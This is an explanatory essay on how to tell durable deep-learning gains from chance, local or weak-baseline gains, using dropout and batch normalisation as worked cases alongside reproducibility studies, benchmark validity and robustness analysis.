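# Durable techniques in deep learning: what dropout, batch normalisation and residual connections show about which reported gains are real

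## Why a reported gain in deep learning needs a second test

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers to do things like recognise images, transcribe speech and write text. Much of its research literature consists of papers that propose a change to a network or its training and report better results. Many of these improvements disappear when other researchers try the change on other data, with other training choices or in a larger network. A few of the changes have held up for years, including dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step; batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through the network; and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

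The two kinds of paper look much the same when published. Both contain a table in which the new number is better than the old one. Judging such a table takes some knowledge of how people train and measure networks.

### Training a network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. For example, a classifier for colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels takes as input the brightness values of the pixels, about three thousand numbers. It outputs a score for each of ten labels, such as "frog", "truck" and "ship", and the label with the highest score is its answer.

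The layers sit between the input and the output. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces every negative value with zero. The program computes the intermediate results, called activations, afresh for each photograph, but the weights stay the same from one photograph to the next. The word "deep" refers to the number of layers. According to Fleuret's *The Little Book of Deep Learning*, the best-performing networks have tens of layers, and typical image networks have between 10 million and 100 million weights.

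Nobody sets those weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and a large collection of photographs that already have the right labels. A formula called the loss condenses the network's mistakes on these photographs into a single number. Calculus then gives the gradient, which specifies for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

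new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The factor η is the learning rate. Training is slow or gets stuck early if η is too small, and the weights keep overshooting a good solution if it is too large. Computing the gradient over the whole collection at every step would be slow, so practitioners estimate it from a small batch of photographs, which gives a noisier result. Training typically takes several million steps.

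The loss is usually a stand-in for what the researcher cares about, which here is the error rate, the share of photographs that get the wrong label. The error rate has no useful gradient because a tiny change in one weight mostly leaves every label the same. Training therefore lowers the loss, which changes more smoothly, and the researcher measures the error rate afterwards. A change to the network can improve either the loss or the error rate without improving the other.

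A hyperparameter is a setting, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the number of layers, that the researcher chooses before training and that gradient descent does not learn. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the photographs. Two runs that differ only in their seed end up with different weights, and usually with slightly different error rates.

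### Measuring a change

A network with enough weights can do very well on the photographs it trained on and badly on new ones, a failure known as overfitting. Researchers guard against it by dividing their labelled data into three parts. They use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to compare hyperparameter settings, such as three learning rates. They keep the test set out of both steps and use it for the final measurement.

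A benchmark is a public dataset with an agreed test set and an agreed measure of success, so that different groups can compare their results. The photographs in the example match those of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results. Hardt finds it surprising that benchmarks have worked, because according to statistical theory a test set should be kept hidden, while practitioners put theirs on the internet for everyone to use. Yet popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, a far larger image collection, although their accuracy figures do not carry over. This agreement is more reassuring for comparisons between whole models than for tests of one small change to a model, where the two versions may perform almost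 equally well.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 8.0% of its test photographs. A researcher adds a new method, trains the network again, and the error falls to 7.6%. The network without the method is the baseline, and the reported gain is 0.4 percentage points. On a test set of 10,000 photographs, the number of mistakes has fallen from 800 to 760. The comparison is fair only if the researcher tuned the baseline's hyperparameters as carefully as the new version's. The result also comes from a single setting, meaning one combination of dataset, model, model size, training recipe and measure of success. The gain might have been smaller with a different random seed, or become a loss on a different dataset.

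The new method may not have caused the whole drop, because researchers often change several things at once. The improved classifier may also have been trained for longer, for example. To separate the two effects, researchers can run an ablation, which the online guide *Ablations* describes as removing one piece at a time and measuring what happens. If they remove the new method, keep the longer run and get an error of 7.7%, the method accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.4 points, and the extra training accounts for the rest.

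A good ablation is strong evidence only about the setting in which the researcher ran it. Readers also see only the ablations that authors chose to publish. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the AI company Hugging Face's long account of training its own language models, contrasts the clean, structured ablations in published reports with the late-night debugging behind them, and says the reports "only show what worked".

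### Why theory seldom settles the matter in advance

Researchers usually cannot calculate in advance whether a method will help. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that mathematics and code specify a network and its training completely, whereas physicists have no such specification of a physical object. But the mathematics is intractable because it involves millions or even trillions of weights inside deeply nested functions, and real data are too messy for the clean assumptions that make proofs possible. So researchers mostly start with a baseline they can reliably reproduce and explore variations on it, rather than deriving a prediction and then testing it.

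Even Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging, grant that practitioners train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily work.

There are useful exceptions. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that describe how the loss falls as the network, the data or the amount of computation grows. Theory about extremely wide networks predicts how the best learning rate shifts with the size of the network. Both help someone plan a bigger version of a network that already works, but neither is much help in predicting whether a new component that cut the error by 0.4 points in one setting will do so in another. Simon and colleagues hope that theory will greatly reduce the need for hyperparameter tuning. That would help here too because,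 as Nguyen notes, comparisons between algorithms depend critically on the hyperparameters, and it is often hard to tell whether a result comes from the method or from the particular configuration.

Several groups have measured how well experts predict which ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked which idea had won on more of the benchmarks in the paper. They recruited 25 specialists in language processing and gave them 45 pairs, with five specialists judging each pair on a topic they knew. The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), where coin-flipping would give about half. Counting only the best specialist on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised the figure to 60.0%.

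Forty-five pairs is a small sample, and the true accuracy of such panels could well be some way above that of a coin flip. The outcomes are also partly predictable. A language model that Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons and supplied with related papers got 64.4% of the same pairs right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly describes these outcomes as very hard to predict, but says that researchers form useful intuitions from patterns in earlier work.

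Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide similar evidence from a cleaner experiment in *ArchitectureIQ*. They generated artificial datasets, wrote three training recipes for each, and asked people and language models to pick the best one. They ran every recipe with ten seeds and kept only questions with a clear winner, so the task was easier than judging a typical paper, where the difference may be small. Guessing would score 33%. Ten machine learning researchers averaged 51%, and the best scored 66%. The leading language models scored about 76%.

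The leading models were right 85–87% of the time when the recipes differed only in the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights, including the learning rate). When the recipes differed only in the design of the network, most of those models were right 58–61% of the time, and the best human was right 65% of the time. Normalisation and residual connections are part of the network's design, so they belong to the harder category.

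Ren and colleagues also built pairs of questions with identical recipes but different datasets. Where changing the dataset changed the winner, the models' accuracy fell to 46–50%. Someone who ignored the dataset would give the same answer to both questions and so could score at most 50%. The models could predict fairly well which recipes tend to be good, but could hardly predict when a good recipe stops being the best one. The test used only artificial data, but a reader needs to make that second prediction to guess whether the gain on the tiny photographs will hold elsewhere.

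Forecasts of this quality can help a laboratory decide which experiment to run first, but they cannot replace the experiment. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes what it calls machine learning's "iron rule", that in practice the case for a new method rests largely on beating the best previous result on a relevant benchmark. By that rule, the classifier's 7.6% error is sufficient evidence for the new method if the previous best was 8.0%, but it leaves open whether the method will help anyone else.

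### The informal test

As a rule of thumb, many practitioners trust a method once many people have found that it helps in many settings.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote in their 2022 overview of the field that new approaches cannot reliably be judged just by thinking about them, so research communities need "the test of time". They applied this to peer review as well as theory. In 2014 the conference now called NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other had accepted. If expert committees disagree that often, acceptance by one of them is weak evidence that a method works.

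Hendrycks and Woodside give residual connections as an example of a method that passed a second test. The technique first succeeded on ImageNet, then also helped with text and speech, which are very different sorts of data. The two authors add that deep learning methods are often not obvious even in hindsight, and that it is hard to see, for example, why residual connections work. They judge whether the technique works by its record and do not require an agreed explanation first.

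They also describe how a paper can look stronger than it is. Authors sometimes report results on CIFAR-10 but leave out CIFAR-100, a companion benchmark with images of the same size in 100 classes, often because the method did not do well enough there. Reviewers do not always notice. Other authors improve on one measure but do worse on another. Wider use is a reasonable remedy for both problems. Whoever built the 7.6% classifier can choose which benchmarks go into the paper, but can't control whether other people later try the method on speech recordings or in a network a hundred times the size, where it could fail.

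Hendrycks and Woodside call the test of time a filter for bad ideas, which is a more modest claim than the rule of thumb. A filter can remove most bad ideas and still let some through. People may keep using a method out of habit or because their software includes it by default, and a method that helped in 2015 may do nothing for today's networks. How far is a method's survival across many settings and years evidence that its gain is real, and where does that informal test mislead?

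## What counts as a real gain, and how repetition bears on it

Provided that the researcher tuned the baseline with equal effort, the photograph classifier's gain of 0.4 percentage points is the sum of three parts, which nobody can separate with a single experiment:

g(s) = m + u(s) + e

Here g(s) is the observed gain in setting s, m is the method's average gain over a stated range of settings, and u(s) is the amount by which the true gain in setting s differs from that average. The last term, e, is chance, which includes the effects of the seed and of which photographs were in the test set.

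A 0.4-point gain can have several causes, and researchers can tell them apart only by repeating the experiment. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Case | Source of the 0.4 points | Same setting, new seeds | New setting, well-tuned baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General gain | m = 0.4, u(s) near 0 | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |
| Local gain | m = 0, u(s) = 0.4 | about 0.4 | positive or negative, averaging 0 |
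| False gain, chance | e = 0.4 | about 0 | about 0 |
| False gain, weak baseline | baseline scores 0.4 too low | about 0.4 | about 0 |

The formula assumes equal tuning, so it does not cover a weak baseline. This is also the most awkward case, because new seeds do not expose it. Anyone who repeats the experiment with the same poorly tuned baseline will get the 0.4 points again, as reliably as if the gain were real.

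A local gain, meaning one that appears only in some settings, is still real. Someone who only classifies tiny photographs should use a method that helps with them, but it is a mistake to expect the same benefit elsewhere.

The value of m depends on the range of settings. A method that adds 0.4 points to image classifiers and nothing to language models has a general gain over image classifiers but only a local one over all neural networks. A general gain also doesn't have to appear every time. The ecologist Richard Levins wrote of his own field, in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), that a scientific generalisation may apply to most tropical forests or the majority of beetles and still make good sense, although a mathematician would have little interest in a theorem that held "often".

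### Five ways to repeat a result

Researchers use "reproducible" to mean several things. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers on reproducibility and sorted them into eight topics, ranging from whether authors can get their own results again to whether software keeps working as its code and data change. Only 4.0% of the papers dealt mainly with applying the original code to new data, which Raff and colleagues consider one of the field's most glaring gaps.

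Five kinds of repetition matter for judging a gain: re-running the original code, writing new code from the paper's description, changing the hyperparameters, moving to a different setting (transfer), and continued success over years and across research groups (durability).

Re-running the code is the easiest kind of repetition and tests the least. In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) trained eight kinds of network on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and changed only the random starting weights between trials. The ranking of the networks varied greatly between trials. The usual remedy is to fix the seed, so that anyone who runs the code gets the same winner. But this only repeats the same value of e without removing it, so a different seed may still produce a different winner.

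In their main experiment, Bouthillier and colleagues trained ten well-known networks on six image datasets with ten seeds each. They picked one run per network at random, ranked the networks, and repeated this 1,000 times. Using a different seed would often have changed which network came out best, especially on the easier datasets, where the networks' scores overlapped most. The ranking was steadier on CIFAR-100, but a researcher can't know that without training each network several times. The study covers only image classification, but the reasoning should hold wherever the best models' scores overlap. The effect appeared even though image classification has an undisputed measure of success.

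Writing new code is a harder test. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff tried to re-implement 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without looking at the authors' code. A paper passed if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He did not require exact matches. A method reported as 700 times faster could pass if it was 300 times faster, and as a last resort he accepted results within 10% of the published numbers. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

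Raff's failure to reproduce the other 93 papers does not show that their gains were false, and he rarely suspected that they were. He did not record the reasons for his failures at the time, but later recalled ambiguous notation, missing steps, gradients that he had to work out himself, and unstated hyperparameters. He sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. Missing information probably explains much of that difference, although authors with sound results may also be more willing to answer. Raff worked without the authors' code, and his success rate did not differ significantly between papers with released code and papers without it.

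The 63.5% is also a poor estimate of the rate for the whole field. One person made all the attempts and chose the papers, many of them for a software library he was writing. Some described popular methods that already had other implementations and lecture notes, which would raise the rate. Others came from areas he knew less well, and in The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* he called his success rate a lower bound. He never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a cluster of computers, which is a serious limitation because so much research now depends on them.

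The 162 successes are good evidence that those results did not come from a bug in the original code. They are much weaker evidence of how the methods perform in other settings, because Raff was trying to confirm the papers' own claims. If a paper compared its method with a weak baseline, a faithful re-implementation could include the same baseline.

Two implementations of the same method can also perform very differently. *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review of evaluation failures by Liao, Taori and colleagues, describes a comparison of three implementations of TRPO, an algorithm that learns by trial and error. On a simulated running task, the best implementation earned an average reward of nearly 2,000, while another earned 500. A paper that compared its new algorithm with the worse implementation could report a large gain that came entirely from the choice of code.

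The networks that Bouthillier and colleagues trained also show that the ranking of two designs can depend on whose hyperparameters are used for both. They included residual networks and a rearranged version called PreActResNet, whose inventors had reported that it was better. With hyperparameters from the inventors' paper, PreActResNets beat ordinary residual networks on CIFAR-10. When Bouthillier and colleagues tuned every network separately on every dataset, with an equal budget, the ordinary version did better on CIFAR-10, although PreActResNets kept a slight advantage over all six datasets together. This does not refute the original claim, because the inventors had used much deeper networks, with 110 to 1,001 layers, while Bouthillier and colleagues used networks with 18 and 101.

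A gain transfers when it reappears in a setting other than the one in which the method was proposed. Residual networks beat an older design called VGG on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Liao and colleagues use this as their example of what they call algorithm transfer, in which a method's advantage over a suitable baseline on one problem goes along with an advantage on another. A later paper, *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (Liao, Taori and Schmidt, 2022), contrasts residual connections, which have helped on many problems, with methods that exploit accidental patterns in one dataset. Such methods can pass every test on that dataset, including re-implementation with new random seeds, and still fail on another.

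A durable technique has also been tested by many people over time. Batch normalisation was introduced in 2015. Bouthillier and colleagues considered the original experiments too few to support its inventors' claims about why it worked, but in 2019 they called the evidence that it improves large networks undeniable. By then, other researchers had rejected the original explanation. Long use is therefore much stronger evidence about whether a method helps than about why it does.

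### What a benchmark score can support

Liao and colleagues drew on 107 papers that criticised evaluations in many parts of machine learning, and they divided the faults into failures of internal and external validity. Internal validity is whether a comparison is sound for a single benchmark, with its particular dataset and measure of success. External validity is whether the result carries over to other problems. In terms of the formula, chance and weak baselines threaten internal validity, while a large u(s) threatens external validity.

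CIFAR-100 has an internal fault: about 10% of its test images have duplicates in the training set, so a network can score well on them by memorising the training images. When researchers removed the duplicates, performance fell by as much as 14% in relative terms. Classifiers trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had an external fault. Most of the positive training images contained a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition, and the classifiers had learned to detect the drain. They did well on the benchmark but badly on new patients, who had no drain yet.

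Testing on more datasets would catch some of these faults, but most papers use few. Liao and colleagues sampled 103 papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2021 and found that more than 65% tested on three datasets or fewer.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* sets out what a score can support as a small piece of logic:

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measured scores of a set of models imply very little without additional assumptions. Even to conclude that a model would make mistakes about as often on new examples from the same source as on the test data, a researcher must assume that the test data played no part in building the model, that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and that there are enough of them. A claim about image classification in general also requires that the result hold on related datasets and under other measures, and that the benchmark represent the task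 well.

ImageNet meets these conditions for only some conclusions. When researchers rebuilt its test set following the original procedure, models did about 11–14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same, much as it does between ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that ImageNet scores support claims about which model is better, but not claims about error rates on images in general.

Even when the ranking of models is stable, the size of a gain can change. In one re-examination of ImageNet, experts supplied several acceptable labels per image where the original had one. The ranking stayed largely the same, but the differences between models shrank, so a gain of 0.4 points could easily become too small to matter.

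### The argument from durability

Practitioners who trust a method because it has lasted are relying on an argument that they seldom write out. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A method with a general gain usually beats a well-tuned baseline when someone tries it in a new setting.
2. A method without a general gain seldom does.
3. The tests are at least partly independent, so the mistake or coincidence behind one success does not also produce the others.
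4. The method has succeeded in many such tests, and people would have heard about its failures.
5. Therefore the method is more likely to have a general gain than it was before the tests.

The conclusion is only that the probability has risen. Premise 4 is usually a guess, because people treat a method's wide use as a proxy for successful tests. How far the probability rises depends mainly on premises 2 and 3, as an example with invented figures shows.

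Suppose that 10% of newly proposed methods have a general gain. A method that has one shows a clear gain in a new setting with probability 0.8, and a method that lacks one does so with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 new methods, 100 are then real in this sense and 900 are not. Each independent test keeps 80% of the first group and 20% of the second:

| Independent successes | Real methods left | Other methods left | Probability that a surviving method is real |
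| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 1 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 2 | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| 3 | 51 | 7 | 88% |

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The odds that the method has a general gain start at 1 to 9, and each success multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After one success, which is roughly what a published paper provides, the odds are 4 to 9, so the method probably still lacks a general gain.

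Now suppose the three tests are fully dependent because three groups run the same code on the same data with the same seed. If the first test succeeds, the other two will too, whether or not the gain is real. The second and third tests therefore remove no methods from either column, and the probability stays at 31%.

Most actual tests lie between these extremes. Suppose two groups write their own code but copy the same weak baseline. If a method without a general gain passes the first test, it then passes the second with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2. A method with a real gain still passes with probability 0.8. The second success therefore raises the probability that the gain is real from 31% to only 37%, while an independent success would have raised it to 64%.

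The standard for success also matters. If two versions of a network are equally good, the new one will still score higher about half the time by luck. If any higher score counted as a success, the 0.2 chance of a false success would become 0.5, and three independent successes would raise the probability only to 31%, no higher than one success under the stricter standard. A useful test therefore requires a gain larger than the noise floor, which is the spread of scores among runs that differ only by seed.

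A failed test divides the odds by four in this example, so three successes and three failures leave the method at 10%, where it began. Someone who hears only about the successes would put it at 88%. The same bias arises on a smaller scale when a researcher tries many noisy runs and reports only the best.

### Why independence matters

Philosophers of science call this kind of reasoning robustness analysis. The idea owes much to Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Biologists work with mathematical models they know to be simplified, and so partly false, and need to tell whether a result reflects the biology or the simplifications. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", by which he meant that biologists should compare several models with different simplifications and trust the results they share.

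Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through an example. In a classic model of predators and prey, V is the number of prey and P the number of predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators (unrelated to the average gain above), a is the capture rate, and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. Setting both equations to zero gives the average populations, P = r/a for predators and V = m/(ab) for prey, so the ratio of predators to prey is rb/m. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls and prey become relatively more common.

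The model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall in regular cycles forever. It no longer predicts this once the modeller adds a limit, K, to the number of prey that the environment can support. The ratio becomes r(abK − m)/(aKm), which still falls when r drops and m rises. So the effect of the pesticide, unlike the endless cycles, holds in both models. It also holds when the modeller adds a maximum rate at which each predator can capture prey.

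The value of such agreement depends on how independent the models are. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, borrowed a calculation from reliability engineering. If each of n independent routes to a conclusion fails with probability p, they all fail with probability pⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. The same calculation applies in the Bayesian example, where a method without a general gain passes one test with probability 0.2 and three independent tests with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, so only 7 of the 900 were left. Wimsatt warned of "illusory robustness", where people wrongly assume that several lines of evidence are independent, which makes the multiplication invalid however many lines there are.

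Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, raised a more basic objection. They argued that if a scientist knows that at least one of the models is true, then whatever all of them imply must be true. But if the scientist knows that every model is false, or does not know whether any is true, the models' agreement proves nothing. Since modellers normally know that their models are false, Orzack and Sober doubted that agreement among models could be evidence at all, particularly as the procedure uses no data.

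In his 1993 reply, Levins said that this misdescribed the models, which are partly true and partly false. They share a core, C, such as the basic relation between predators and prey, and each adds its own variable part, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C implies the same result when combined with each variable part, and those parts cover all the plausible alternatives, then C is responsible for the result. Scientists use observation to choose the core and later to test the predictions. Weisberg similarly argues that the analysis shows that a certain structure will produce a certain result if nothing interferes, and that scientists still have to find out whether the structure exists in a given case.

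Part of the objection does not apply to deep learning, because each test of a method is an experiment on data. The more general worry still applies, since a hundred tests that share a fault can all give the same wrong result. Levins's reply offers a way to look for such a fault. The method corresponds to the core, and the dataset, the network, the training recipe, the code and the baseline are the variable parts. Anything besides the method that stays the same in every test could also explain the gain. If fifty groups have all tested a method on photographs with one laboratory's training code, the gain may depend on the photographs or on the code. Another test of the same kind would add little. A success on speech recordings, with newly written code and a carefully tuned baseline, would count against both explanations.

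## What dropout, batch normalisation and residual connections do, and the first evidence for them

Dropout, batch normalisation and residual connections were each first reported as a better number in a paper's table, like the photograph classifier's gain of 0.4 points. They had not yet been in use for years, so the only evidence for them was the original experiments, which varied a good deal in how many settings they covered and how fair their comparisons with the baseline were.

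Most of the original comparisons used one training run per network, so we need later work to estimate how much results vary by chance. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) reports a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points in accuracy for an ImageNet classifier trained with 100 seeds. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports a similar figure for 50 seeds, with about 0.5 points between the best and the worst. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.14 points, so chance alone would seldom produce a gain above 0.3. This is a rough guide, because results from older networks may have varied more.

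CIFAR-10 has a smaller test set and more noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) cites seeds whose scores differed by 1.3 points under a standard recipe. Its own experiments show that seeds with unusually good scores on one set of test images do no better than average on a second set. Those networks happen to suit the first set of images and are hardly better classifiers than the others.

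### Dropout

Dropout is a method for reducing overfitting. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) attributed overfitting partly to units that are useful only in combination with particular other units. (A unit is one of the sums in a layer, together with the simple function applied to it.) Such a combination can fit the training examples by accident and then fail on new ones. A well-known remedy is to average the predictions of many separately trained, different networks, but this multiplies the computation needed for both training and use.

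Dropout gets some of the benefit of averaging from a single network:

1. For each training example, the program draws a random number r for every unit in the chosen layers. It is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
2. The program multiplies each unit's output by its r, which removes the units that drew a 0.
3. It computes the loss and the gradient with the surviving units only, and updates the weights after each batch as usual.
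4. After training, it keeps all the units and multiplies their outgoing weights by p.

The usual choice of p is 0.5 for units inside the network and about 0.8 for the inputs.

Suppose four units output 2, 4, 1 and 3, and a unit in the next layer gives them weights of 1, 0.5, −1 and 2. Their contributions are 2, 2, −1 and 6, which add up to 9. The sum is 8 if dropout removes the second and third units, and 1 if it removes the first and fourth. The average sum over all 16 possible combinations is 4.5, because each contribution is present half the time. After training, every unit is present, so the sum would be 9, twice the average during training. Halving the weights brings it back to 4.5.

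A variant rescales during training instead, by dividing the surviving outputs by p. The sums in the example become 16 and 2, the average over all combinations becomes 9, and the trained network needs no adjustment. The Rényi Institute's lecture notes, *Dropout, Normalization, and Residual Layers*, use this version.

A network with n units contains 2ⁿ smaller networks of this kind, all of which share weights. Training uses only a tiny fraction of them, and the full network with scaled weights is used in place of their average. According to Hinton and colleagues, in a classifier with a single layer of hidden units (those between input and output), the scaled network gives exactly the geometric mean of the smaller networks' probabilities. In deeper networks it gives an approximation. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, tested the approximation on handwritten digits by averaging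 the predictions of randomly sampled smaller networks. They needed about 50 samples to match the scaled network, and further samples improved the result only slightly.

For a linear model, one can work out the effect of dropout exactly. If the target is t, the inputs are xⱼ and the weights are wⱼ, the expected squared error for one example is:

E[(t − Σ rⱼwⱼxⱼ)²] = (t − p Σ wⱼxⱼ)² + p(1 − p) Σ wⱼ²xⱼ²

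The first term on the right is the error of the scaled model. The second is a penalty on large weights, similar to the one in ridge regression, a much older method. In the example above, the penalty is 0.25 × (4 + 4 + 1 + 36) = 11.25, and most of it comes from the contribution of 6. Dropout therefore penalises reliance on one strong input most heavily. Srivastava and colleagues knew of no equivalent formula for deep networks.

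The 2012 paper covered five datasets, and the 2014 paper added three. Five of the eight contain images, and the other three contain speech, text and genetic data respectively. This table gives the error rates for seven of them. The ImageNet result comes from the 2012 paper, and the others appear in the 2014 paper.

| Dataset | Kind of data | Error without dropout | Error with dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
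| MNIST | handwritten digits | 1.35% | 1.05% |
| Street View House Numbers | photographed digits | 3.95% | 2.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | tiny photographs | 14.98% | 12.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | tiny photographs | 43.48% | 37.20% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| TIMIT | speech | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Reuters | news articles | 31.05% | 29.62% |

The eighth dataset was about how cells cut and rejoin RNA, and had fewer than 3,000 training examples. An ordinary neural network scored 440 bits on a measure where higher is better, and a network with dropout scored 567. A Bayesian neural network, which averages many networks and gives more weight to those that fit the data well, scored 623. These results are roughly what one would expect if dropout approximates proper averaging with less computation.

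Most of these gains are far too large to be due to chance. Srivastava and colleagues trained dropout networks with ten seeds on two of the datasets and reported errors of 12.6 ± 0.1% on CIFAR-10 and 1.08 ± 0.04% on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 gain of 2.4 points is more than 20 times the ± figure, and the MNIST gain of 0.30 points is about seven times. If the ± figures are standard errors of the mean, single runs vary about three times as much, and the MNIST gain is only a little over twice the spread between single runs.

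Hinton and colleagues had also made a small repeated comparison on MNIST. They took five networks pretrained on unlabelled digits and finished training each with and without dropout. The networks made 103, 97, 94, 93 and 88 mistakes without dropout and 83, 79, 78, 78 and 77 with it, so the worst network with dropout made fewer mistakes than the best without it.

The baselines for speech and photographs may have been at a disadvantage, because Hinton and colleagues tried many network designs and kept the one that did best with dropout. They partly corrected for this. According to the paper's appendix, the ImageNet baseline left out two large layers that overfitted badly without dropout, and the CIFAR-10 baseline left out one layer. The 6.2-point gain on ImageNet therefore comes from dropout together with the larger network it made usable. The extra layers could not have produced the gain alone,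 since they made the results worse without dropout.

The 2014 paper's CIFAR-10 baseline came from another group, which had tuned it with an automatic search. That makes it a stronger baseline, although other differences between the two networks may account for some of the 2.4 points.

The cleanest comparison is on MNIST, where Srivastava and colleagues tuned several remedies for overfitting on the same network. A standard penalty on the weights gave an error of 1.62%. Capping the size of each unit's incoming weights gave 1.35%, and combining that cap with dropout gave 1.05%. Nearly half of the improvement could therefore have come from the cap, but a reader who saw only the first and last figures would credit dropout with all of it.

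Dropout also became famous through the 2012 ImageNet competition, where a network that used it had a top-5 error of about 16%, against about 26% for the best older methods. (Top-5 error is the share of images for which the right label is not among the program's five best guesses.) The gap is strong evidence for deep networks but hardly any evidence for dropout, because the older methods were not neural networks.

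Srivastava and colleagues also tried six network designs on MNIST without retuning the hyperparameters for each, and dropout helped in all six. Among the datasets, dropout helped least on the news articles. They attributed this to the 200,000 training examples, because overfitting is a minor problem with that much data. Networks with dropout typically took two to three times as long to train.

### Batch normalisation

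Batch normalisation was meant to make training faster. Each layer's inputs depend on the weights of all the layers before it. Every update changes those weights, so each layer has to keep adjusting to inputs whose typical size and spread have changed. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, called this change in inputs internal covariate shift, and thought it was why practitioners had to use low learning rates and choose the starting weights with care. This account is best read as their motive for the method, since *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) found no link between the method's benefit and a reduction in this shift.

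Rescaling the activations between training steps, the obvious solution, can make training fail. Suppose a layer adds a learned constant b to its input, and the program then subtracts the average. Gradient descent raises b to lower the loss, but the subtraction cancels the increase. The network's output and loss stay the same, so the next step raises b again, and b grows without limit. Ioffe and Szegedy saw models diverge in early experiments of this kind.

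They therefore made the rescaling part of the network, so that the gradient takes it into account. For a batch of m examples, a given activation has the values x₁ to xₘ, and the layer computes:

μ = (1/m) Σ xᵢ

σ² = (1/m) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

The first two lines give the batch's mean and variance. The third shifts and scales the values so that their mean is 0 and their variance is about 1, with a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero. The last line applies a scale γ and a shift β, which gradient descent learns along with the weights. They let the network undo the normalisation where that lowers the loss.

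If one activation is 2, 4, 6 and 8 across a batch of four photographs, its mean and variance are both 5, so the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With γ = 2 and β = 1, the layer outputs −1.68, 0.11, 1.89 and 3.68.

If an update doubled the weights just before this step, the activations would become 4, 8, 12 and 16, but the normalised values would stay the same. The effect of an overly large update is therefore less likely to grow from layer to layer, and Ioffe and Szegedy argued that this makes higher learning rates safe. Larger weights also receive smaller gradients, which slows their growth.

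The third photograph's activation of 6 became 0.45 in this batch. In a batch with activations of 6, 8, 10 and 12, the same activation would have become −1.34. This dependence on the rest of the batch acts as random noise during training. Ioffe and Szegedy found that it reduced overfitting, so they could weaken or remove dropout.

The same dependence would be a defect in a finished classifier, because a photograph's label should not change with the other photographs in its batch. After training, the program therefore replaces μ and σ² with fixed averages collected over many training batches, so a batch-normalised network computes something slightly different in use from what it computed in training.

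The Rényi Institute's notes also describe a related method, layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance across the activations of a single example. It works the same way in training and in use, and suits data of varying length, such as text.

Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalisation on two image datasets. On MNIST they used a small network with three layers of 100 units, mainly to show that the method made the activations steadier. It also raised the network's accuracy. The main experiment was on ImageNet and used Inception, then a leading design for that dataset.

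| Network | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalisation only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With seven further changes, including a learning rate 5 times higher | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same, with a learning rate 30 times higher | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

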